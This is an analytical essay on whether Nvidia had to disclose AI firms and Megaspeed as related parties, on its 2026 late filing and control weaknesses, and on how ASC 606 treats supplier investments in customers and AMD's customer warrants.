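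### Whether Nvidia's customers qualify

The case that Nvidia need not treat OpenAI, Anthropic or CoreWeave as related parties rests on three premises:

1. A company that Nvidia has invested in is its related party only if Nvidia controls it or can significantly influence it.
2. Nvidia has far less than 20% of the votes in each of the three.
3. Nothing besides its votes gives Nvidia significant influence over them.

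One objection to premise 1 is that ASC 850 also covers parties that can influence Nvidia. OpenAI appears to generate a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from cloud companies that buy its chips, so perhaps it could press Nvidia for favourable treatment. That seems unlikely while customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, and being a large customer gives OpenAI no vote at Nvidia. One of the three could also be a related party if an Nvidia director or executive had a large private interest in it. Outsiders can't rule that out, because only insiders would know.

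Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are each probably below 4%. Its 47.2 million CoreWeave shares are 10.66% of the Class A shares but carry only 3.27% of the votes, because the founders hold most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. All three stakes appear to be below 20% of the votes, the level at which an investor is presumed to have significant influence. But 20% is a presumption and not a cut-off, so even exact figures for each stake would not settle whether Nvidia has significant influence.

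Premise 3 is the weakest, as CoreWeave illustrates. CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs, so when chips are scarce, Nvidia can largely decide how fast it grows. Nvidia is also a customer and paid CoreWeave $326.3 million in 2025. It has agreed, until 2032, to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, a contract worth $6.3 billion according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). ASC 323 lists both dependence on the investor's technology and large transactions with the investor as signs of significant influence.

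However, CoreWeave's proxy statement attributes its exclusive use of Nvidia's GPUs to its contracts with its own customers. CoreWeave's directors and executives together control 72.3% of the votes. The proxy statement describes Magnetar's former right to nominate a director but mentions no such right for Nvidia. Nearly every AI company, including Microsoft, depends on Nvidia's chips. If dependence on a dominant supplier were enough to create a related-party relationship, most of Nvidia's customers would be its related parties, and the label would give readers very little information.

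That last reply applies better to Microsoft than to CoreWeave. Microsoft could fall out with Nvidia and still raise money easily, while CoreWeave would lose a shareholder, a customer and a buyer for its spare capacity. Still, CoreWeave's founders hold most of the votes and can refuse what Nvidia asks for with its 3% stake. CoreWeave is probably not a related party of Nvidia, but that position would be hard to defend if Nvidia had a board seat.

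OpenAI is a harder case. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre costs, three and a half times the size of its investment. Needing a guarantee that large gives OpenAI a reason to keep Nvidia happy, whatever Nvidia's share of the votes. OpenAI has also signed large chip deals with AMD and Broadcom, two of Nvidia's competitors, which suggests it was pursuing its own interests. But it announced those deals in October 2025, ten months before the guarantee, so they are weaker evidence about its independence now. Whether OpenAI counts as a related party may depend on contract terms that neither company has published, such as whether Nvidia can veto OpenAI's choice of chips in the buildings it guarantees.

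Anthropic is the clearest case of the three. It runs much of its work on chips designed by Google and Amazon, both of which have invested heavily in it. Rijo reports that Broadcom, another Nvidia competitor, has $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Nvidia owns less than 3% of Anthropic and two rival suppliers are also investors, so it has little chance of setting Anthropic's policies.

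Related-party status would also lead to less disclosure than critics may expect. NVIDIA (2026) named Anthropic among its newer customers in its letter to shareholders, but OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing from cloud companies. A related-party note would show Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, its guarantee and any direct sales to the company. It would probably leave out the GPUs that Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave bought to serve OpenAI, because Nvidia sold those to the cloud companies.

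### One sale, two sets of filings

The same chip sale can be a related-party transaction for the customer and an ordinary sale for the supplier. The table shows how the classification depends on the supplier's stake in the customer. It assumes that the customer is listed in the US and has one class of shares, and that there are no other signs that the supplier influences it.

| Supplier's share of the customer's votes | Related party in the supplier's accounts | Related party in the customer's accounts | Related person in the customer's proxy statement |
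|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | No | No | No |
| Over 5%, up to 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Over 10%, under 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20% or more | Normally yes | Yes | Yes |

CoreWeave's 2026 proxy statement has a section headed "NVIDIA Related Party Transactions", which describes its supply arrangement with Nvidia and the $2 billion share sale of January 2026, in which Nvidia paid $87.20 a share and nearly doubled its holding. The section also lists Nvidia's payments as a customer, including $59.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 3% of CoreWeave's revenue. But CoreWeave did not mention Nvidia in the related-party note of its 10-Q for that quarter. It reported the share sale in a different note, without naming the buyer.

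CoreWeave's quarterly accounts and proxy statement both appear to follow the rules. Nvidia holds more than 5% of the Class A shares, so Item 404 applies. It has less than 10% of the votes, so it is not a principal owner under ASC 850. The quarterly accounts report the $2 billion investment without naming the investor, so shareholders need the proxy statement to learn that it came from Nvidia, which also made CoreWeave's chips.

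The proxy statement gives no dollar figure for the chips CoreWeave bought from Nvidia, only Nvidia's share of CoreWeave's purchases from suppliers, which was 17% in 2025. That share is low for a company that uses only Nvidia GPUs, presumably because CoreWeave buys many of them inside servers from other manufacturers.

Of the three customers, CoreWeave is probably the only one whose filings provide some of the information missing from Nvidia's. Item 404 also covers Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to offer shares to the public. But Nvidia's stake is probably below 5%, so Anthropic would not have to list Nvidia as a large shareholder. OpenAI is private and does not have to file a proxy statement.

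## The Megaspeed case and relationships that executives do not report

Whether Nvidia should have reported its customer Megaspeed as a related party depends on a personal relationship, not a shareholding. Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that runs on Nvidia's chips. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), Jensen Huang told the Senate banking committee on 3 December 2026 that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. If that relationship made Megaspeed a related party, Nvidia probably left a required note out of its accounts.

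Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases come from outside Nvidia. *Nvidia – Jensen Knew and He Must Go* (Dubitsky, 2026), a post by a critic of the company, cites Bloomberg's analysis of customs records. The analysis found that at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 GPUs, went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *The Situation at Nvidia Just Went From Bad to Worse* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a CNBC figure of at least $4.8 billion since mid-2024. Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed could be lower, because customs values may include servers that other manufacturers built around Nvidia's chips.

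### From the board inquiry to the missed deadline

Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November 2026, after media reports about the relationship. Its independent members hired outside lawyers to find out whether Huang had broken US law or company policy. Huang resigned a few days later. On 17 November Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 25 October but did not file its 10-Q, which it usually files on the same day.

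The gap between Nvidia's results and its filing was unusual but broke no rule, since the deadline was 4 December. footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle* (2026) notes that Nvidia also filed a week after its results in May 2024. It also reports that Nvidia rewrote about a third of the cautionary language in its results release. The additions covered the investigation and, more relevant to circular deals, "revenue under agreements with neoclouds".

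The Wall Street Journal reported on the same day, 17 November, that the SEC had opened a civil investigation, including into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. Reuters reported on 20 November that SEC enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues, and Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day. Dina (2026) reported in *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* that the inquiry is at an early stage and may not lead to charges. Neither Reuters nor the New York Times could establish which accounting issues the SEC is reviewing.

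Both of them pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country. In 2025 it switched from customers' billing addresses to the location of their headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. Revenue billed there had risen 70% to $104 billion, according to the Financial Times. The New York Times says Nvidia made the change after the paper's October 2025 report on Megaspeed. Although the timing looks bad, many companies based elsewhere route their invoices through Singapore, so reporting by headquarters arguably shows shareholders more clearly who is buying. Megaspeed's purchases are also less than 5% of the $104 billion on either estimate, so hiding them would be an odd reason to change the whole breakdown. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says it is unclear whether the SEC inquiry is linked to the change or to Huang's conduct.

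The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, before finishing its investigation. On 1 December Colette Kress, the finance chief, told a UBS conference that Nvidia still expected to file the 10-Q on time (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). Three days later Nvidia missed a quarterly deadline for the first time since 2006.

The SEC treats a late 10-Q as on time if the company files a notice explaining the delay and then files the report within five extra days. Nvidia's extension ran to 9 December. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Governance Probe Delays 10-Q as Jennis Trust Trustee Files Derivative Complaint* (2026) reports that the company had not filed by the early hours of that day. Semafor had reported that the finance team was aiming for 9 December but that some directors wanted more time. A company that misses the extension generally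 loses access for about a year to the short registration form that lets it sell new securities quickly. That would inconvenience Nvidia, which borrowed $25 billion in June. Nasdaq can also start delisting proceedings, as it did after Nvidia filed late in 2006.

### What Nvidia admitted

In its *Notification of Late Filing* (2026), Nvidia explained the delay by admitting that senior managers "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy requires. As a result, the finance staff and the committee that reviews Nvidia's disclosures did not learn of certain relationships in time to consider "whether related party disclosures may be required".

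Another weakness concerned Nvidia's staff hotline. Employees had made reports involving a "former executive officer", but nobody passed the outcomes to the right people, and company policy did not specify when to do so. Nvidia does not name the officer there, but it probably means Ajay Puri, its former head of sales, whose relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer is also under investigation.

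These admissions undo earlier statements because of Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and publish their conclusion. At large companies, the outside auditor must also audit the controls. Controls with a single material weakness on the assessment date cannot be judged effective, even if the accounts contain no errors.

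In the *Controls and Procedures* section of the 10-K for the year to 25 January 2026, Nvidia's managers concluded that its disclosure controls were "effective to provide reasonable assurance". Disclosure controls are broader than financial reporting controls and include the procedures for getting information to the people who prepare SEC filings. On 3 December Nvidia decided that investors should no longer rely on this conclusion, or on the matching ones in its April and July 10-Qs. It also withdrew its managers' separate conclusion on financial reporting controls as of January.

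Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on the opinion that its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had issued on the company's financial reporting controls. PwC's separate opinion on the accounts still stands. But an auditor that trusts a company's controls can check fewer individual transactions, so PwC may have to consider whether it checked enough.

Nvidia says the weaknesses "did not result in a misstatement" of its past accounts. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told MarketWatch that this "appears to remove the bigger risk" (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026). That is reasonable as far as the revenue and profit figures go.

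Whether Nvidia met its disclosure duties is less settled. The notes are part of the accounts, so Nvidia's assurance implies that it left out no material note about a related party. Nvidia does not explain how it reached that view, and it did so less than four weeks after the board began its investigation, which is still going on. Nvidia is also re-examining some shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan, including their accounting, and reviewing its disclosures after the congressional hearings. The assurance covers only the accounts, not what Nvidia had to report in its proxy statement under Item 404.

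### Whether the relationship makes Megaspeed a related party

Huang is a related party of Nvidia because he runs it, and so are members of his immediate family. ASC 850 defines immediate family by influence and requires no particular degree of kinship. The purpose of the rule supports an argument for including a romantic partner, who may well have more influence over an executive than a brother does. Readers also have as much reason to doubt that the executive's company dealt independently with a partner's employer as with a brother's.

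The SEC has accepted similar reasoning about auditors. In 2016 it charged Ernst & Young over a partner's romantic relationship with the chief accounting officer of a company she audited. But the test for auditors is whether a reasonable investor would doubt their impartiality, so any kind of relationship can count, whereas ASC 850 refers to family members. Even IAS 24, the international standard, extends only to a "domestic partner", and an affair does not make someone a domestic partner. The argument that a romantic partner counts as "immediate family" almost certainly fails.

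Treating the executive as family would make her a related party, but it wouldn't automatically make her employer one. To show that her employer is one too, critics need ASC 850's catch-all for parties whose influence could keep a company from pursuing its own interests.

The argument under the catch-all would be roughly that Huang can decide who gets scarce chips, and that his relationship with a Megaspeed executive gave the executive some influence over him or gave him some influence over Megaspeed. On this argument, either could have led Nvidia to favour Megaspeed against its own interests, for instance by selling to a buyer that its compliance staff wanted to turn away. Tangermann reports that Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for months after adding it to an internal "no sell" list. US authorities had been investigating suspected smuggling of restricted chips to China, which Megaspeed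 denies.

Those sales are the most troubling fact in the case, but they are weak evidence against Huang unless he was involved in them. A sales team with a target to meet can ignore a list without the chief executive's help. Selling chips to a willing buyer also usually serves Nvidia's interests. The catch-all concerns influence over a company's management or policies, and a favour on one order falls short of that. Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025, so any influence through her job had probably ended before most of Nvidia's recent growth.

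But Nvidia can't settle the question by showing that Megaspeed paid normal prices. The catch-all depends on what a party *can* do, so unused influence would still count. The relationship could affect Megaspeed's status only while it overlapped with her job there, and Nvidia gives no dates for the relationship in its notice.

On the facts published so far, Megaspeed was probably not a related party. That conclusion would change if evidence showed that Huang had stepped in to get it chips, that the executive controlled Megaspeed, or that Huang had money in it.

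### Item 404 and the case of Ajay Puri

Item 404 covers relatives such as spouses, parents, children, siblings and in-laws, as well as anyone who shares the executive's household, apart from tenants and employees. Huang's relationship therefore does not make the former Megaspeed executive a related person unless they lived together.

Huang is a related person under Item 404, so Nvidia would have had to report its sales to Megaspeed if he had a "direct or indirect material interest" in them. A stake in Megaspeed or a loan to it would qualify. Whether a purely personal interest could qualify is harder to say. Item 404 doesn't limit the word "interest" to money, and the SEC has told companies to judge materiality by the information's significance to investors in all the circumstances. Most shareholders would want to know if the chief executive were romantically involved with someone at a customer.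 But the rule's instructions deal with shares, positions and payments, and if personal motives counted, companies would also have to ask their executives about friendships and feuds. The narrow reading would probably win, but it is uncertain enough that a careful lawyer would not have advised against disclosure.

Puri's case has attracted less attention and fits the related-party rules better. In March 2026 he married a Super Micro executive, according to Inquisitr, which cites reports by CNBC and The Wall Street Journal. The board's investigation concerns his relationship with a former Super Micro sales leader. A wife is immediate family under both sets of rules, and ASC 850 lists vice presidents in charge of sales as management. Super Micro sells servers built around Nvidia's chips and had about $22 billion of sales in its 2025 financial year, so it almost certainly buys much more from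 Nvidia than Megaspeed did.

Super Micro would still become a related party under ASC 850 only if Puri's wife, or Puri through her, could significantly influence its policies, which a senior salesperson normally can't. Under Item 404, the only question is whether she had a material interest in Nvidia's sales to her employer. She quite possibly did if her pay depended on how many servers Super Micro sold and Puri's department helped decide how many chips Super Micro received. Item 404 exempts people whose only interest comes from sitting on the other company's board or owning less than 10% of it, but it has no similar exemption for the other company's executives.

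The timing doesn't rule this out either. Item 404 covers the period from the start of the last financial year until the proxy statement, which Nvidia usually publishes in May, so a marriage in March falls within it. The strongest disclosure claim may therefore concern Puri and Super Micro rather than Huang and Megaspeed, with whom the dispute began.

### Small sums and Staff Accounting Bulletin 99

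Even if Megaspeed was a related party, Nvidia would have needed to disclose the sales in a note only if they were material. Nvidia earned about $120 billion in fiscal 2026, so the 5% rule of thumb gives a threshold of $6 billion. The profit on Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware would have been below that even if Megaspeed had bought it all directly from Nvidia that year and the chips had cost nothing to make.

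The SEC's staff warned companies against stopping there in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999. Among the circumstances that can make a small error material are that it:

- turns a loss into a profit or hides a missed earnings forecast;
- increases managers' pay;
- affects the company's compliance with regulations;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

The first two have little bearing on Megaspeed, since leaving out a note does not change revenue or profit. The last two could matter a great deal. If the investigators find that shipments to Megaspeed broke export rules, and that the missing note helped hide why Nvidia made them, a single $50 million shipment could be material.

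The bulletin also allows companies to consider how strongly they expect the market to react. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on the reports of an accounting inquiry and 7.8% on the day of the late-filing notice. These falls are poor evidence of how much a note about Megaspeed alone would have mattered to investors, because they were reacting to Huang's conduct, the export-control inquiries and the chance of errors in the accounts all at once.

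A more direct argument for materiality is that the note would have concerned the chief executive and a customer under federal investigation. If Megaspeed met the definition of a related party, Nvidia would find it very hard to defend the omission by arguing that the amounts were too small to matter. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether Megaspeed met that definition.

### How a company corrects past accounts

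A missing note can be an accounting error, just as a wrong number can. If the error is material to accounts already published, the company must restate them. It tells investors, normally within four business days, that they can no longer rely on the old accounts, and then publishes corrected ones. Nvidia restated three years of accounts after its 2006 review of stock options, to correct the cost of paying staff in shares.

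A company makes a revision if the error was too small to mislead readers of the old accounts but it can't leave the error uncorrected or put the whole correction in the current period. It corrects the old figures when it next publishes them beside new ones, without withdrawing the earlier accounts. Accountants call a restatement a "Big R" and a revision a "little r". Since 2023, either can force executives of listed companies to return bonuses calculated from the wrong figures.

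Nvidia has announced neither. On 3 December it withdrew conclusions about its controls, which is serious but does not correct any accounts. If it later decided that Megaspeed had been a related party, it would disclose the relationship and the sales for each year shown. Revenue and profit would stay the same, so executives would probably keep their bonuses. The Taiwan review could be more expensive, because fines or cancelled sales would change those figures.

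### What the auditor has to do

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of public companies, sets out their duties on related parties in its standard AS 2410. The auditor must ask managers who the company's related parties are, what transactions it has had with them and why. The auditor must also question the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. It must test whether the company's list of related parties is complete, using what it learns elsewhere in the audit from evidence such as contracts, board minutes and sales on unusual terms.

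An auditor that finds signs of an undisclosed related party must investigate. If the auditor confirms that one exists, it must ask managers why they left the party out, determine why the company's controls missed it, and look for other dealings with the same party. The auditor must also reconsider how far it can trust what managers have told it, and report significant findings to the audit committee.

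These duties help only if auditors can find evidence of a relationship. PwC had reason to look at Megaspeed's purchases, because the New York Times had reported on Megaspeed before PwC gave its opinion on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 accounts. But a private relationship does not appear in invoices or contracts, and auditors have no power to search executives' phones. They rely on executives to answer honestly, much as Nvidia's finance staff did.

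PwC will face the problem again when it audits the accounts for the year to 31 January 2027. Before PwC signs its opinion, Nvidia's chief executive and finance chief must confirm in a letter, among other things, that they have told the auditor about all related-party dealings. If Huang is still chief executive, he will sign that letter, and PwC will have to decide how much weight to give it.

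## When an investment in a customer reduces reported revenue

A supplier's investment in a customer can affect the revenue it reports whether or not the customer is a related party, because ASC 606, FASB's standard on revenue from customers, applies to every sale. The standard determines whether the supplier may record a sale at all and how much of the price counts as revenue. Its core principle, as Grant Thornton summarizes it, is that revenue is the amount the seller expects to be entitled to in exchange for its goods. If a supplier sells chips for $10 billion and hands $1 billion back to the customer, its revenue is $9 billion. In a circular deal, it is hard to work out how much of the investment was really money handed back.

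### Whether the sale counts at all

A supplier can record revenue only if its contract with the customer meets several conditions. One is commercial substance, which means the supplier expects the contract to change the risk, timing or amount of its future cash flows. FASB included this condition because companies had passed goods back and forth to inflate their sales, as some telecom companies did around 2000. Two chip suppliers that sold each other $1 billion of identical chips on the same day would not meet this condition, because the trade would not change either supplier's future cash flows.

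The $10 billion deal easily meets this condition. The supplier exchanges chips that other buyers wanted for shares in a young cloud company, which might double in value or become worthless. This changes the supplier's risk, even though its own cash paid for the chips. The condition therefore excludes sham sales but not sales that depend on the supplier's money.

The supplier must also think it probable that it will collect substantially all of what the customer owes. US accountants often take "probable" to mean a likelihood of about 75% or more. The supplier has to consider whether the customer is able and willing to pay. If the supplier has just invested $10 billion in cash in the customer, the customer is plainly able to pay, so the investment helps the deal meet this requirement even though it also makes the deal look suspicious.

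Suppose the supplier had instead sold the chips to the same start-up on credit, with payment due over three years. If collection was not probable, it could not record any revenue on delivery. It would generally have to treat any payments as a liability until it had delivered everything and collected nearly all the money, or had ended the contract. A supplier therefore has an accounting reason to buy shares in a financially weak customer rather than sell to it on credit, though the chance of a large gain on the shares is probably a stronger reason.

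If a customer seems able to pay at the time of the sale but later cannot, the supplier records the unpaid bill as a credit loss, which is an expense, and does not reduce revenue. But if the supplier expected from the start to accept less than the stated price, only the lower amount counts as revenue.

### Contracts negotiated together

A supplier could sign a chip order and buy the customer's shares a few days later under a separate contract. ASC 606 requires a seller to treat contracts as one if it signs them at about the same time with the same customer, or with the customer's related parties, and either the two sides negotiated them as a package with a single commercial aim or the payment under one depends on the other. ASC 606 doesn't set a number of days for "about the same time".

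Nvidia's original plan to invest in OpenAI would have been hard to treat as separate from its chip sales, because each payment depended on OpenAI deploying more Nvidia systems. The February 2026 investment dropped that condition, and Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave often buys the chips OpenAI uses. Microsoft has used the equity method for its large stake in OpenAI, which makes OpenAI its related party. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI could therefore, in principle, be accounted for together with a Microsoft chip order. But the companies would have had to negotiate the two together, which seems unlikely because Microsoft buys chips for many customers besides OpenAI.

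The most important rule covers payments that a seller makes to its customer, and it applies even when the contracts are separate.

### Paying $5 billion for shares worth $4 billion

Consideration payable to a customer is anything of value that a seller gives its customer as part of their dealings. It can be cash, credit or shares (RSM, *FASB issues guidance on share-based consideration issued to a customer*, 2025). The most common kind is a rebate. Nvidia deducts the cost of its customer programmes, mainly rebates and marketing support, from revenue, and had set aside $7.4 billion for them at the end of July 2026.

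A seller need not deduct a payment to a customer from revenue if it gets something distinct in return that is worth what it paid. For example, a chip supplier that buys office furniture from a customer that makes furniture would record an ordinary purchase. If it pays more than the furniture is worth, it must deduct the excess from revenue. If it cannot reasonably estimate what the furniture is worth, it must deduct the whole payment.

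ASC 606 refers here to a "good or service", and shares are not clearly either. Accountants generally apply the same comparison to shares anyway, because otherwise a supplier could disguise any rebate as an investment.

Suppose the supplier sells the cloud company $10 billion of chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make, and pays $5 billion for some of its shares. The result depends on what the shares are worth:

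| $ billion | Shares worth 5 | Shares worth 4 | No reasonable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Cost of the chips | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Profit on the sale | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| Shares recorded at | 5 | 4 | 0 |

In every column, the supplier receives $10 billion and pays out $5 billion. If it pays a fair price for the shares, the investment does not change its reported revenue, no matter how much the customer needed the money.

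In the middle column, the supplier can recover the missing $1 billion by recording a gain if other investors later pay a price that values its stake in the customer at $5 billion. Its total profit is then the same as if it had paid a fair price, but $1 billion of it appears in investment gains instead of revenue. Shareholders who value the supplier on its sales and margins will care about the difference, because they expect sales to recur.

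Even a large overpayment would explain only a little of Nvidia's growth. If all of the $31.0 billion it added to its private holdings in the six months to July 2026 had gone to customers, and it had overpaid by $1 in every $5, as in the example, it should have deducted $6.2 billion from revenue. That is about 5% of its operating profit, enough to concern an auditor. But even if Nvidia had deducted the whole $31.0 billion, revenue would still have grown by 62% from a year earlier.

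Nvidia doesn't have to publish a deduction of this kind on a separate line, so shareholders cannot tell whether it has made one.

The rule is also difficult to apply because Nvidia's largest investments are in companies that mostly rent its chips. ASC 606 covers payments to the seller's customer and to "other parties that purchase the entity's goods or services from its customers", in the words of IAS Plus, Deloitte's accounting news site. A manufacturer must therefore deduct from its revenue any coupons it gives to a shop's customers. But when Anthropic rents computing time from Microsoft, Microsoft keeps the chips, so on a literal reading Nvidia could overpay for Anthropic's shares without deducting anything from its sales to Microsoft.

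The rule's purpose supports the opposite reading, because a payment that leads Anthropic to rent more Nvidia chips through Microsoft works much like a coupon. Nvidia could reasonably defend the literal reading unless its investment agreement required Anthropic to use a set amount of Nvidia hardware.

### Why private valuations are hard to check

Anyone could compare the price Nvidia paid for its CoreWeave shares with the market price. For a private company such as OpenAI, the obvious check is what other investors paid in the same funding round. SoftBank was the closest to an outside investor in OpenAI's February round, but its affiliate SB Energy has since agreed to lease data centres to OpenAI.

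Investors in the same round can also receive different rights, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Some investors may be paid first if the company is sold, or may get extra shares if a later round is priced lower. The headline valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, as if all shares carried the same rights. A supplier that pays the full price for shares with weaker protection has overpaid.

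Under US rules, fair value is the price that buyers in the market would generally pay, which excludes any premium that only one buyer has a reason to pay. A pension fund buying a stake in a cloud company wants only a return on the shares, but a chip supplier also wants the company's next order, so it can rationally pay more. Nvidia's stated aim of strengthening its competitive position is a motive that a pension fund lacks, but it doesn't show that Nvidia overpaid.

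The rule is weakest for the stakes that are hardest to value. Two honest valuers could easily put the same stake in a young company at $4 billion and $5 billion. The supplier's managers can pick a figure within that range, and an auditor would struggle to prove them wrong. The investment is also unlikely to fall in the table's last column, because a recent funding round almost always gives the managers a price to cite.

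The same comparison applies when a supplier rents computing capacity from a customer that buys its chips. If the supplier pays more than the market rent, it should subtract the excess from its chip revenue.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD made the opposite kind of deal in October 2025, when it gave its customer OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, according to WWT's *AMD and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*. OpenAI earns the first part of the warrant when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD GPUs, and further parts as its purchases rise to six gigawatts.

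The exercise price is one cent a share, so OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all 160 million shares. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions, and AMD's share price must reach a series of targets. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors that the last target is $600 (Futuriom, *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal*, 2025). At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion.

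AMD gave Meta a very similar warrant in February 2026. It also covers 160 million shares at one cent each, according to the AMD filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Meta has committed to buy only the first gigawatt, and purchases that approved third parties make for Meta count towards the targets. Together, the two warrants cover shares equal to about a fifth of the 1.63 billion that AMD had outstanding in July 2026, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

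AMD receives nothing for the warrants except orders, so their value is a discount and reduces its revenue. Under ASC 606, the supplier measures that value using ASC 718, the standard on share-based pay. If the warrant counts as part of the supplier's own equity, the supplier values it once, on the grant date. Suppose a supplier grants a warrant worth $12 billion to a customer that is expected to buy $60 billion of chips in six orders of $10 billion. Each order then brings in $10 billion of cash and $8 billion of revenue. If the supplier's share price later triples, the customer holds shares worth $36 billion, but the total deduction from revenue is still $12 billion.

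Until recently, companies disagreed about when to make this deduction. IAS Plus reports that FASB received a request in November 2023 to settle the matter. Some companies treated a purchase target as a performance condition, like a manager's sales target, while others treated it as a service condition, like a requirement that an employee stay for three years. With a service condition, a company could choose to ignore the chance that the recipient would fall short until it did. A supplier that made this choice deducted the cost of warrants that its customer would probably never earn, and recovered the revenue only when the customer missed the target.

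FASB clarified its rules on share-based payments to customers in May 2025 with ASU 2025-04. Baker Tilly explains that a performance condition now includes any target based on the volume or value of a customer's purchases. BDO's *Share-based Consideration Payable to a Customer* confirms that the supplier measures such awards under ASC 718. The supplier must assess whether the customer will probably reach the target and deduct from revenue only the warrants it expects the customer to earn.

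The update also ended the option to ignore likely forfeitures on awards with a service condition, according to KPMG's *Share-based consideration payable to a customer* (2025). It clarified that the supplier should not apply ASC 606's usual restriction on uncertain revenue, which stops a seller from recording amounts it may well have to reverse.

The revenue reported for each order therefore depends on the supplier's forecast. Suppose the customer in the example earns the $12 billion warrant only if it places all six orders. The supplier thinks this is improbable, so it deducts nothing and records $10 billion of revenue for each of the first three orders. The customer's prospects then improve, and by the fourth order the supplier expects it to place all six. The supplier must deduct $2 billion for the fourth order and another $6 billion for the first three, so the fourth order adds only $2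 billion of revenue.

A supplier therefore reports higher revenue early on if it doubts that its customer will place all the planned orders. Shareholders should be suspicious if a chief executive publicly promises six orders while the company's accounts are based on three. AMD's warrants vest in steps, so a change in forecast would affect its revenue less than in this example.

Share-price targets work differently from purchase targets. The supplier accounts for the chance of missing a share-price target when it first values the warrant, and it does not reverse the revenue deduction if the target is missed. AMD could therefore end up deducting from revenue the cost of shares that OpenAI never receives.

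The update applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and companies may adopt it early, according to EY's *FASB clarifies guidance on share-based consideration* (2025). AMD's next financial year begins on 27 December, so the company will be among the first large ones required to follow the update.

The warrants are already affecting AMD's results. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's November earnings call, reports that AMD started volume shipments of its newest AI chips in the third quarter, with OpenAI and Meta among the customers. It also reports large non-cash adjustments to the value of the customer warrants. These affect AMD's profit under US accounting rules but not its free cash flow or its "non-GAAP" results, the adjusted figures that companies publish alongside the official ones.

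A warrant valued once on its grant date would not produce adjustments like these. A company keeps revaluing an award until both sides have agreed on its key terms, and AMD and its customers may not yet have settled some of them, such as the price of later gigawatts. Another possible explanation is that AMD treats part of the warrants as a liability, which it must revalue every quarter. ASC 718 requires liability treatment if vesting depends on something other than service, performance or the share price, and some of OpenAI's commercial and technical conditions might fall outside those categories.

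AMD can fairly leave the revaluations out of its adjusted profit, since a rise in its own share price is not a cost of making chips. Leaving out the original value of the warrants would be much harder to justify, because that value is a price cut that dilutes AMD's shareholders. Free cash flow does not reflect the price cut at all, because OpenAI pays the full price for its chips in cash.

ASC 606 thus appears to be stricter for AMD than for Nvidia, although both companies are helping OpenAI buy chips. AMD must deduct the value of its warrants from revenue, while Nvidia can invest $30 billion without deducting anything. The difference makes sense if Nvidia's shares in OpenAI are worth what it paid, because Nvidia then has an asset in return for its money, whereas AMD gave its warrants away. If the shares are worth less, the shortfall is the same kind of discount as AMD's, but Nvidia has to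 deduct it only if its managers and auditor agree that it exists.

### Warrants that Nvidia received

In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia also received warrants from other listed companies, which it does not name, giving it the right to buy their shares over the next three to five years. The warrants have a notional value of $4.8 billion, which is roughly what Nvidia would pay to use them all. Nvidia estimated that the warrants were worth $824 million.

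When a customer pays partly in shares or warrants, ASC 606 requires the seller to include their value, measured at the start of the contract, in the price. If a customer paid $10 billion in cash and $0.8 billion in warrants, the seller would record $10.8 billion of revenue as it delivered the chips. FASB's ASU 2025-07 clarified how the revenue rules apply to share-based payments from customers, as BDO's *Derivatives Scope Refinements and Scope Clarification for a Share-Based Noncash Consideration* describes. ASC 606 governs such warrants until the seller has an unconditional right to them, and the rules for financial instruments apply after that.

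Nvidia recorded the warrants as an asset but "substantially deferred" the benefit, meaning it will count most of their value as income only as it provides whatever it promised in return. This treatment is cautious because Nvidia could otherwise have reported a profit of several hundred million dollars just for signing contracts.

Nvidia doesn't explain what it gave for the warrants. In the same quarter it began promising to rent unsold capacity from certain cloud companies that buy its chips, so the warrants may be payment for those promises. The deferred amount will eventually become revenue if the warrants were part of the price of chips, but it would more naturally reduce Nvidia's rental costs if they were payment for the rental promises.

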